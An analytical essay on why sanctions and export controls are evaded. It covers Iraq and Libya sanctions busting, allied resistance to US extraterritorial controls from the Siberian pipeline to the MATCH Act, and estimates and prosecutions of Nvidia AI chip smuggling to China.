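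Early's *Busted Sanctions* cites an estimate that the sanctions on Iraq contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. When an interviewer put figures of that order to Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, she replied that "we think the price is worth it". The child-mortality figures behind much of the outrage were probably wrong. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the survey that produced the best-known number. But people in the 1990s did not know that when they judged the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* attributes markedly looser enforcement in the region, and sometimes open defiance, to growing sympathy for the Iraqi people.

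Most of the illicit money came from trade agreements that Iraq signed with neighbouring governments. The Iraq Survey Group estimated Iraq's earnings from each agreement.

| Country | When the trade began | Iraq's estimated earnings under sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1983, renewed every year | $4.4 billion |
| Syria | 2000 | $2.8 billion |
| Turkey | 2000, replacing private deals | $710 million |
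| Egypt | late 2001 | $33 million |

Together these agreements brought in about $8 billion of the $10.9 billion that the group believed Iraq raised illicitly between 1990 and 2003. Another $1.7 billion came from abuse of the Oil-for-Food Programme, and private smuggling made up most of the rest. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the UN inquiry under Paul Volcker, put smuggling outside the programme at about $11 billion, as Dawn reported. Unlike the group's total, that figure excludes kickbacks and surcharges, which the inquiry put at a further $1.8 billion. The committee accused nearly half of the 4,500 companies in the programme of making such payments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

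Jordan is the strongest evidence against perceived illegitimacy as the main reason governments stop enforcing sanctions. Iraq earned about $400 million a year in Jordan between 1991 and 1995, when the embargo had its widest support. Jordan depended on Iraqi oil, and in May 1991 the UN committee supervising the sanctions "took note" of Jordan's oil imports without approving or condemning them.

Syria and Turkey signed their agreements only in 2000, after sympathy for Iraq had spread. That timing is equally consistent with an explanation based on legitimacy and one based on money. Iraq sold both countries crude for about $6 a barrel less than the UN-authorised price. Turkey agreed to take roughly 54,000 barrels a day in 2000, which made its discount worth about $119 million a year. Syria used the cheap Iraqi oil at home and exported its own at the market price. Syria was also under growing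 American pressure, which made friendship with Baghdad politically attractive, and it let military goods through more readily than any other neighbour of Iraq. Its conduct looks more like a response to its dispute with the United States than a judgement on the fairness of the embargo.

The United States, the chief sponsor of the sanctions, was not trying very hard to stop this trade. Every year, American administrations exempted Turkey and Jordan from the penalties that US law prescribed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2005) found evidence that the United States and other UN members had acquiesced in the open sale of billions of dollars of oil. According to a passage from the Senate investigation quoted by Democracy Now! (2005), Washington at times "actually facilitated" the illicit sales. MEED's *Financing a weapons programme* lists Turkey's lending of its air bases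 for patrols over northern Iraq among the political reasons for lax enforcement. Neighbours who expected no punishment had little reason to stop the trade, whether or not they considered the sanctions legitimate.

The companies that sold Iraq military and dual-use goods are a slightly better test, because they came from many countries and their number rose steeply between 1995 and 2003. The Iraq Survey Group blames high profits, poor export controls, negligent oversight and a lack of international condemnation. The lack of condemnation could well reflect lost legitimacy. But the budget of Iraq's main procurement agency rose from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003, which would have drawn in new suppliers even if everyone had considered the embargo legitimate. One Iraqi businessman told the Senate investigators that his oil smuggling was "an act of patriotism", according to Frontline's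 *What Volcker did not probe* (2005). It may have been, but he was also being paid, so his testimony doesn't help separate political motives from financial ones.

In 2001 the United States and Britain tried to win back support for the sanctions by proposing to free most civilian trade while bringing oil purchases by Iraq's neighbours under UN control. The neighbours objected to losing their cheap oil, and Russia opposed the plan. The version that the Security Council passed unanimously in May 2002 let civilian goods through unless they appeared on a list of items with possible military uses, and it did not touch the oil deals. Iraq kept signing contracts with Turkey until February 2003 and with Syria until March, when the invasion began. Ten months is a short time to judge the reform, but the trade continued after it had answered the humanitarian complaint and left the profits in place, as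 one would expect if profit was the main reason for the trade.

### Statistical studies of sanctions busting

Libya and Iraq are well known because what happened there was dramatic, so they may not be typical. In a study of 96 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002, Early looked for third countries that traded heavily with the target, which he calls trade-based sanctions busting. The main predictors of this trade were the factors that made it profitable. A single such trading partner could sharply reduce the chance that the sanctions would succeed.

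America's allies were far more likely than other countries to become sanctions busters. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* had found the same pattern among allies of sanctioning states in 77 cases between 1950 and 1990. He argues that an alliance gives political cover, because a government hesitates to punish a partner it needs. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, had long been Iran's main route around American sanctions, and this business grew after the Emirates formed a military alliance with Washington in 1994. In the summer of 2012, as part of a scheme to pay Iran for natural gas, couriers flew gold from Istanbul to Dubai in their hand luggage, keeping within the Emirati limit of 50 kilograms a visit. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

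If respect for the sanctioning state's authority made other countries comply, its allies should have complied most. Their trade with sanctioned states is therefore evidence against legitimacy as a strong restraint, but weaker evidence than it first appears. An ally can value the alliance and still think a particular embargo is foolish, and Early's explanation does not depend on knowing what any government thought. Much of this trade was also legal, because a country has no general duty to obey sanctions that another country imposes alone.

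Some governments support a sanctioned state out of conviction, usually with aid. The Soviet Union, China and Venezuela all subsidised Cuba. Early finds that such aid is much rarer than profitable trade with a sanctioned state, because it costs the government money. He expects it only from a rich government that has a strong political motive and, usually, no opportunity to help through profitable trade. A belief that the sanctions were wrong could plausibly have influenced Cuba's three supporters, but all three were also rivals or opponents of the United States.

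Other scholars have asked whether backing from an international organisation, one source of legitimacy, keeps a coalition together. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tried to explain why earlier studies had found that sanctions supported by many countries did no better than those imposed by one. Using cases from 1914 to 1990, he found that cooperation led to smaller concessions from the target than acting alone when no organisation supported it, but helped when one did. The evidence that institutional support helps comes from only 24 episodes, and on one of his two measures of success the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009), using a newer set of cases, found that sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than those by one, contrary to the earlier studies.

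Drezner attributes the failures to governments, not private smugglers. Adding countries to a coalition without institutional support raised the cost to the target, which should not have happened if smuggling had been the problem. The failures came later, when governments changed their minds. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the other main grain exporters promised not to exploit an American embargo on grain sales to Moscow. Within days the Soviets had offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada followed with larger sales of their own, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons. None of these exporters had endorsed the invasion or come to see the embargo as unjust. The defections spread because each one made the next easier, much as the OAU's joint decision made it easier for Libya's friends to defect.

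An organisation can keep governments enforcing sanctions by sharing information, compensating members that lose trade and giving leaders an excuse to resist their own exporters. It may also give the sanctions moral weight, but Drezner's results cannot separate that effect from the effects of these practical services.

Early's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises his later study with Robert Spice of 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002. Sanctions imposed by the European Union and the Arab League restrained those organisations' own members from sanctions busting, but sanctions imposed by the Organization of American States, the OAU and the UN did not. This counts against the idea that a broad mandate makes governments willing to comply, since the UN has the broadest mandate. Early and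 Spice argue that small organisations find it easier to monitor their members and pay those that waver. They add that small groups probably agree more strongly on the need for sanctions. Legitimacy may therefore still matter, if it means real agreement among the governments that must enforce the sanctions rather than just a UN vote.

The finding about the UN may also partly reflect which cases the UN takes on. *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions* suggests that governments seek institutional backing when they expect other countries to undermine their sanctions. If so, UN sanctions would face more busting than other sanctions even if UN approval reduced it.

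### Goods rerouted to Russia

Since 2022 the United States, the European Union and their partners have barred exports of chips, machine tools and many other goods to Russia. They had no UN mandate, which Russia could have vetoed, and most governments never adopted the measures. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov examined trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Western exports to the three countries rose after the invasion of Ukraine, most of all for goods that could no longer go to Russia directly. The extra trade replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so rerouting goods through them was easy and profitable whatever anyone thought of the sanctions.

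A direct test of legitimacy would compare how governments voted on the dispute at the UN with how much restricted trade was later diverted through their countries, after allowing for distance, customs arrangements and existing trade. None of the results above comes from such a comparison. A rough look at the best-known routes shows no clear pattern. When the UN General Assembly demanded on 2 March 2022 that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic abstained, as did China, another major route for controlled electronics. But Turkey and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour, and both became important transit points. The vote did not cover sanctions, which Turkey, for example, declined to join even though it condemned the invasion.

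Threatening foreign banks had a more visible effect. In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise those that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Within months, many banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China were delaying or refusing Russian business, although their governments had shown no sign of becoming more supportive of the sanctions.

### Unequal obligations in the nuclear regime

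The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known denial regime with openly unequal rules. It lets five members have nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. In exchange, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, an obligation that falls mainly on the five. Diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons often say that slow progress on disarmament makes their governments less willing to help with inspections, export controls and sanctions.

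Jeffrey Knopf examined that claim in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), separating several ways in which disarmament might affect cooperation, including resentment of a broken bargain and the strength of the general norm against nuclear weapons. He concluded that the link should be taken seriously, but that it is not automatic and is unlikely to outweigh a government's other interests. On that view, unfairness slightly reduces the help the regime receives, mostly from countries whose other reasons for cooperating are weak. Countries of that sort were also the first to stop enforcing sanctions on Libya.

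Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Toolkit* (2022) that American leverage explains adherence better than perceived unfairness does. States closely tied to the American-led order tended to accept new non-proliferation commitments quickly, often after little more than diplomatic persuasion, while those outside it held out for inducements or gave in to pressure. Many governments in both groups complained that the rules were unfair, so those complaints do little to explain who joined and when.

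Joining a regime is easy to observe, though, so it is easier to reward or punish than the diligence of a foreign customs service. Leverage could therefore explain most of a regime's membership even if perceived unfairness still affected how much the members did to enforce it.

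## Allied resistance to controls that reach abroad

Companies in some allied countries control part of the chokepoint. ASML, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The United States cannot keep those machines from China unless the Dutch government agrees or American rules apply in the Netherlands. Allies have objected to such extraterritorial controls for decades, even when they wanted to keep the same goods from the same country.

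### How one state controls goods in another

American officials need a link between a foreign sale and the United States before they can claim control over it. The link can be ownership. They may treat the French subsidiary of a Texan company as American, although French law treats it as French. The link can also be the origin of the goods. American parts stay under American rules after their first sale, so a foreign buyer may need permission to re-export them, even inside a larger machine. The machine itself usually comes under the rules once controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, 25 per cent for most destinations. The foreign direct product rule can cover even a product with no American parts if the maker used controlled American technology, software or equipment.

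The United States has no police powers in the Netherlands, so it punishes foreign companies mainly by cutting them off from American parts, software and customers. The threat works as long as a company needs these, but it also gives the company a reason to find replacements.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), made the usual objection in written answers to parliament in June. He wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology but holds that each country is responsible for its own laws. European rules also require officials to judge each application on its merits without singling out countries, so a foreign demand to refuse everything bound for China conflicts with those rules. Companies can receive contradictory orders from two governments, as several did in 1982.

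### The Siberian pipeline

In 1981 West European companies signed contracts to equip a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy were to supply turbines built around rotors from General Electric. That December Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, including the rotors. The Europeans had a possible way round the ban, because Alsthom-Atlantique in France could make the rotors under a General Electric licence.

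On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence, even where they had already signed contracts.

On 2 August Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid four firms, including John Brown, from complying with the American rules. Later that month France ordered Dresser France, owned by a Dallas company, to deliver its compressors. West Germany and Italy issued no such orders but told their firms to honour the contracts. The European Community also formally protested that the rules breached international law.

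The first Dresser compressors left Le Havre on 26 August, and Washington immediately barred Dresser France and the main French contractor, Creusot-Loire, from buying American goods. It penalised the British, Italian and German turbine makers as each shipped, though it soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment. On 13 November, less than five months after the extension, Reagan lifted the controls. He announced that the allies had agreed to work towards a stricter common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being party to any agreement.

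European governments had a lot of money at stake. John Brown's contract alone was worth about £104 million, and AEG-Kanis's parent company was seeking protection from its creditors in August 1982. Europe also wanted the gas to reduce its dependence on Middle Eastern oil. The burden looked unequal too. Reagan had ended the embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 and offered Moscow another year of grain in July 1982, while telling Europeans to give up their turbine sales.

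Allied resistance also rested on legal principle. In September 1982, a Dutch court heard a related case against Sensor Nederland, a Dutch firm with an American parent. Sensor had refused to deliver seismic instruments that a French customer had ordered for the Soviet Union. The court, which had no commercial interest in the dispute, found that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over a company formed under Dutch law, and ordered Sensor to deliver.

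The order of events does not settle whether European governments objected to the reach of the controls or to the trade they would lose. The December ban threatened the same contracts, yet governments ordered companies to defy the rules only once the rules applied to European companies. But the June extension also cut off the French rotors, so it raised the cost to Europe as well as giving offence. Trade probably explains why governments cared so much about the contracts, but it explains less well why Margaret Thatcher, who agreed with most of Reagan's Soviet policy, was willing to make obeying him illegal.

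The managers' own views hardly mattered once Britain and France had issued their orders. A firm then risked punishment from the United States if it shipped and from its own government if it didn't, and its own government was closer. Firms would have found the US rules much harder to defy if the allied governments had only complained about them. Congress responded in 1985 by limiting the president's power to break existing contracts through export controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons.

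### Satellites sold as free of American parts

Europeans resisted American satellite controls mostly through engineering. In the 1990s American satellites often flew on cheap Chinese rockets. One such rocket crashed in February 1996 carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, whose engineers helped investigate without an export licence. Members of Congress feared that such help would improve Chinese missiles, so in 1998 they passed a law that moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The move took effect in March 1999.

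ITAR has no minimum threshold for American content. A European company needed the State Department's permission to export a satellite containing even one controlled American component, and it could not expect permission to launch from China. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites it described as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched two of them, Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007. The builder of Canada's Radarsat-2 satellite replaced an American supplier of the spacecraft's main body with an Italian one after trouble with American licences. From 2004 the European Space Agency and national space agencies paid for European versions of components that American rules made hard to obtain.

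American satellite manufacturers lost much of their market share in these years. Trade associations campaigning for looser rules said that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. *The Economist*, in *Earthbound* (2008), gave a smaller drop, from 83 per cent of commercial satellite manufacturing before 1999 to 50 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but both start from unusually good years, when American companies were building the Iridium and Globalstar satellite-telephone networks. That boom ended with the bankruptcies of Iridium in 1999 and Globalstar in 2002.

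American satellite makers probably lost business because of ITAR, but it cannot explain their whole decline. European firms were also merging into stronger competitors, and Boeing had damaged its reputation with faulty solar panels on an important new model. The direct effect of the Chinese launch ban looks small by comparison. Chinese rockets launched about seven satellites from the French manufacturer between 2005 and 2012, while operators worldwide were ordering roughly twenty large communications satellites a year. If American companies had won all seven orders, they would have gained only about four percentage points of the market. ITAR could have lost them other sales, since foreign customers and insurers needed licences even to discuss technical details, and some customers chose a supplier that was simpler to deal with.

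The supposedly ITAR-free satellites contained parts from Aeroflex, an American electronics company. In 2013 Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that included unlicensed exports of controlled components. Thales Alenia Space blamed its suppliers for misclassifying the parts and stopped selling the product line.

Even without resentment, manufacturers had reason enough to redesign their satellites to avoid ITAR, because they could then offer cheaper launches and quicker delivery. The public money for European components also shows a wish for independence, but a government that simply expected more licensing delays would have spent it too. Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The reform removed much of the delay for allies but kept the ban on China, which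 applied however few American parts a satellite contained.

### The toolmaking allies

For several years Washington got most of what it wanted on chipmaking equipment by asking its allies. During Trump's first term, ASML had a Chinese buyer for an extreme-ultraviolet machine, its most advanced type. Washington could not block the sale because the machine contained too little American content, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the newest American proposal. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

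In 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, but it required permission for exports to every region and did not name China as the target, Asia Financial reported. A Japanese official told Reuters (*As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*) that, unlike Washington, Tokyo would not presume that export applications should be denied and would allow exports whenever possible. Among toolmakers, Tokyo Electron indicated that it would align with the American industry, while ASML strongly opposed restrictions because of the likely effect on its profits, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How Japan and its businesses should respond to U.S. economic security policies*.

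In July 2024 American officials warned that they might extend the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept shipping to China. Tokyo Electron's shares fell almost 7.5 per cent, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese seller of export-compliance software. The Dutch and Japanese governments objected, and the United States left their companies out of the next round of restrictions.

That September the Dutch took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that Washington had been controlling directly. This is unusually good evidence that jurisdiction matters to an ally for its own sake. ASML needed a licence before and after the change, so the Dutch government gained the power to decide but little trade, at least at first. A government might want that power to approve more sales later, though. The episode also suggests that extraterritorial pressure can work, because the Dutch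 recovered control by adopting restrictions that Washington already wanted.

### The MATCH Act

U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, went before the House on 2 April. As introduced, it would require allies that make chipmaking tools to match American restrictions on China within 150 days, with one possible extension of 90 days. If an ally missed the deadline, American officials would have to impose the restrictions directly on its companies, and could lift them once the ally adopted equivalent rules.

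The bill's restrictions would cover the servicing of equipment already installed in advanced Chinese plants and all immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than extreme-ultraviolet ones but still important to Chinese chipmakers. American toolmakers are already barred from servicing such plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. The bill's supporters can therefore also appeal to fairness. In a June poll of 1,023 likely American voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), 63 per cent supported the bill and 14 per cent opposed it. The question described the bill as making allied companies follow the same rules as American ones, whereas the Dutch complaint is about equal treatment between governments.

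When the Dutch trade minister visited Washington in June, he objected to "cooperation by force", according to Sterling and Alper in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. In late November he told members of parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He had privately asked the ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington,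 according to a Politico report cited in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

Money is at stake, as it was in 1982. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Sjoerdsma's answers to parliament cite lost turnover as well as sovereignty. Germany is home to two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Portugal has no comparable industry to protect, so its support suggests that the resistance is partly a matter of principle. The Dutch accepted earlier restrictions that also cost ASML sales, but those were narrower, so the more intrusive rule is again the more expensive one.

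Allies have two other reasons to resist the controls. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments do not share the American interest in holding back China's AI industry, and that they benefit when Chinese models compete with American ones. To that extent, they disagree with Washington about the purpose of the controls, and more courteous treatment would not change their minds. They also fear retaliation. A Chinese decree allows Beijing to list foreign organisations that help to carry out another country's extraterritorial rules, so China could punish ASML for obeying the United States.

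South Korea's worry is different because it is mainly a user of the equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip plants in China, and since late 2025 they have needed yearly American approval to bring in tools, which they previously had open-ended permission to do. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *더 강해진 미 대중 반도체 수출통제 법안* reported concern in April that the bill could disrupt upgrades at these plants. The text introduced that month addresses part of the concern by exempting existing plants that remain under foreign ownership, but they would still depend on the yearly approvals.

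On 3 December, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Negotiators had replaced the bill's ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. The Dutch government rejected that compromise and would consider how to resist the law if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

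So far the allies have won some concessions by bargaining. None of the three governments has openly abandoned its controls on China, and no leading toolmaker has announced a machine without American parts. ASML would find such a machine very hard to build because it makes essential light sources in San Diego. The bill would also make redesign nearly pointless, since few modern machines could fall outside it. It covers foreign products with any controlled American content, as ITAR did, and even those containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology.

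Because allies cannot engineer their way around the controls, a determined one would have to resist through law or threats. Prime Minister Rob Jetten declined to say whether he would use ASML's importance to American chipmakers as leverage, and ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Since 1996, an EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The EU extended that law in 2018, when Washington restored its sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total still left Iran because it depended on American banks and investors and risked losing access to them.

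## Smuggling and diversion of AI chips to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling servers built around Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He used to insist that these servers were too big to smuggle. Some are the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds, according to GZERO Media.

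If resentment of a rule makes people break it, this should be easiest to see among smugglers, because investigators read their messages and reporters interview them.

### Routes into China

Chinese institutions buy some restricted chips from suppliers inside China. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, usually as a small part of a larger contract (C4ADS, 2026). Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. Military units sought Nvidia hardware in about 500 instances, according to Tom's Hardware. However, a tender shows only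 that a unit wanted a chip, and the records begin in 2019, three years before the controls.

Traders also divert chips through third countries. C4ADS identified 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, which passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

A company outside China whose real owners are Chinese may also buy chips in its own name. American officials have worried most about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia and had bought about $4.6 billion worth by late 2025. C4ADS thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 processors, while Nvidia had catalogued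 only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware, but in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list after questions from the US Commerce Department.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026. Two weeks earlier, news had broken that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. He resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that the listing had taken too long (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The Commerce Department also listed a Singapore unit of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (Eastland and Diaz,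 *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The criminal investigation continues, while Alibaba and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing and China calls the spying accusation groundless.

Chinese companies can also use AI chips remotely, without bringing them into China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, in southern Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Most of this access was lawful until November 2026 and so does not count as smuggling, but it is relevant to motive. Large Chinese companies paid for access that kept them within American law, which suggests they were not trying to defy it. They may simply have preferred working hardware and no risk of sanctions.

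### How many chips

The most thorough estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. The paper estimates the total in two ways and combines the results.

For the first estimate, the researchers added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists believed had been diverted in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their middle guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but they considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

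The second estimate is based on the market inside China. It multiplies the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, for a total of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

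Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegations in the first calculation. If every Megaspeed chip were where it should be, the total would fall by about 40 per cent. Epoch allows for that possibility, which is one reason its range is so wide.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch's estimate for the same year is similar, at 169,000, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. They differ more on computing power, since Epoch assumes that newer chips made up a larger share of those smuggled.

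Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on indictments or guesses about the number of vendors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, customs services can also record the same cargo differently for innocent reasons, such as when it passes through another port.

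| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, purchases | Chips named in Chinese government records | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million |
| C4ADS, shipments | Chips identified in trade data | 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million |
| CNAS | Model based on known cases and online listings | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | Model based on allegations and the Chinese market | To the end of 2025 | About 660,000 H100-equivalents |
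| Epoch AI, trade gap | Chinese imports minus Malaysian exports | 2024 to 2025 | About $3.2 billion of servers |

C4ADS's totals are tiny because its researchers counted only chips that appeared explicitly in documents they could obtain, and they consider the totals an understatement. The same study's $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed's purchases, by contrast, is the value of everything the company imported into Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* treats the whole sum as hardware that went to China, but C4ADS did not find that all of it went there.

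### Charges and convictions

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Reports of the case often confuse these two amounts. Prosecutors also allege that most of the other servers ended up in China, but they give no total, so Epoch's model allows for anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion worth having gone there.

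Of the three men, only Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is scheduled for September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has been rescheduled for March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third man, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

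Haochun Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in an earlier case. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, published by realamericasvoice. Epoch counts only 1,776 of those chips as having reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by other cases on Epoch's list, they would be worth about $44 million. Even after a conviction, the value reported in a case can be several times the value of the chips that reached China.

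Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, over more than $300 million of servers. Taiwan has brought its own case over 74 servers.

| Case | Value | What the value covers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | All servers the intermediary bought | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |
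| Super Micro | At least $510 million | Servers allegedly sent to China in about three weeks | As above |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million | Servers allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024 | Charges only |
| Taiwan | About $40 million | Servers allegedly smuggled to China | Charges only |

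### What the people involved wanted

Money is the motive in almost every account. The US attorney in the Super Micro case said the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". By the last quarter of the company's 2024 financial year, the intermediary was its eleventh most profitable customer and brought in about $99.7 million, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China. In another case, prosecutors say a front company paid an Alabama supplier $2 million, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

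Traders told journalists about large markups. Epoch lists one broker whose chips cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million, and another whose chips cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million.

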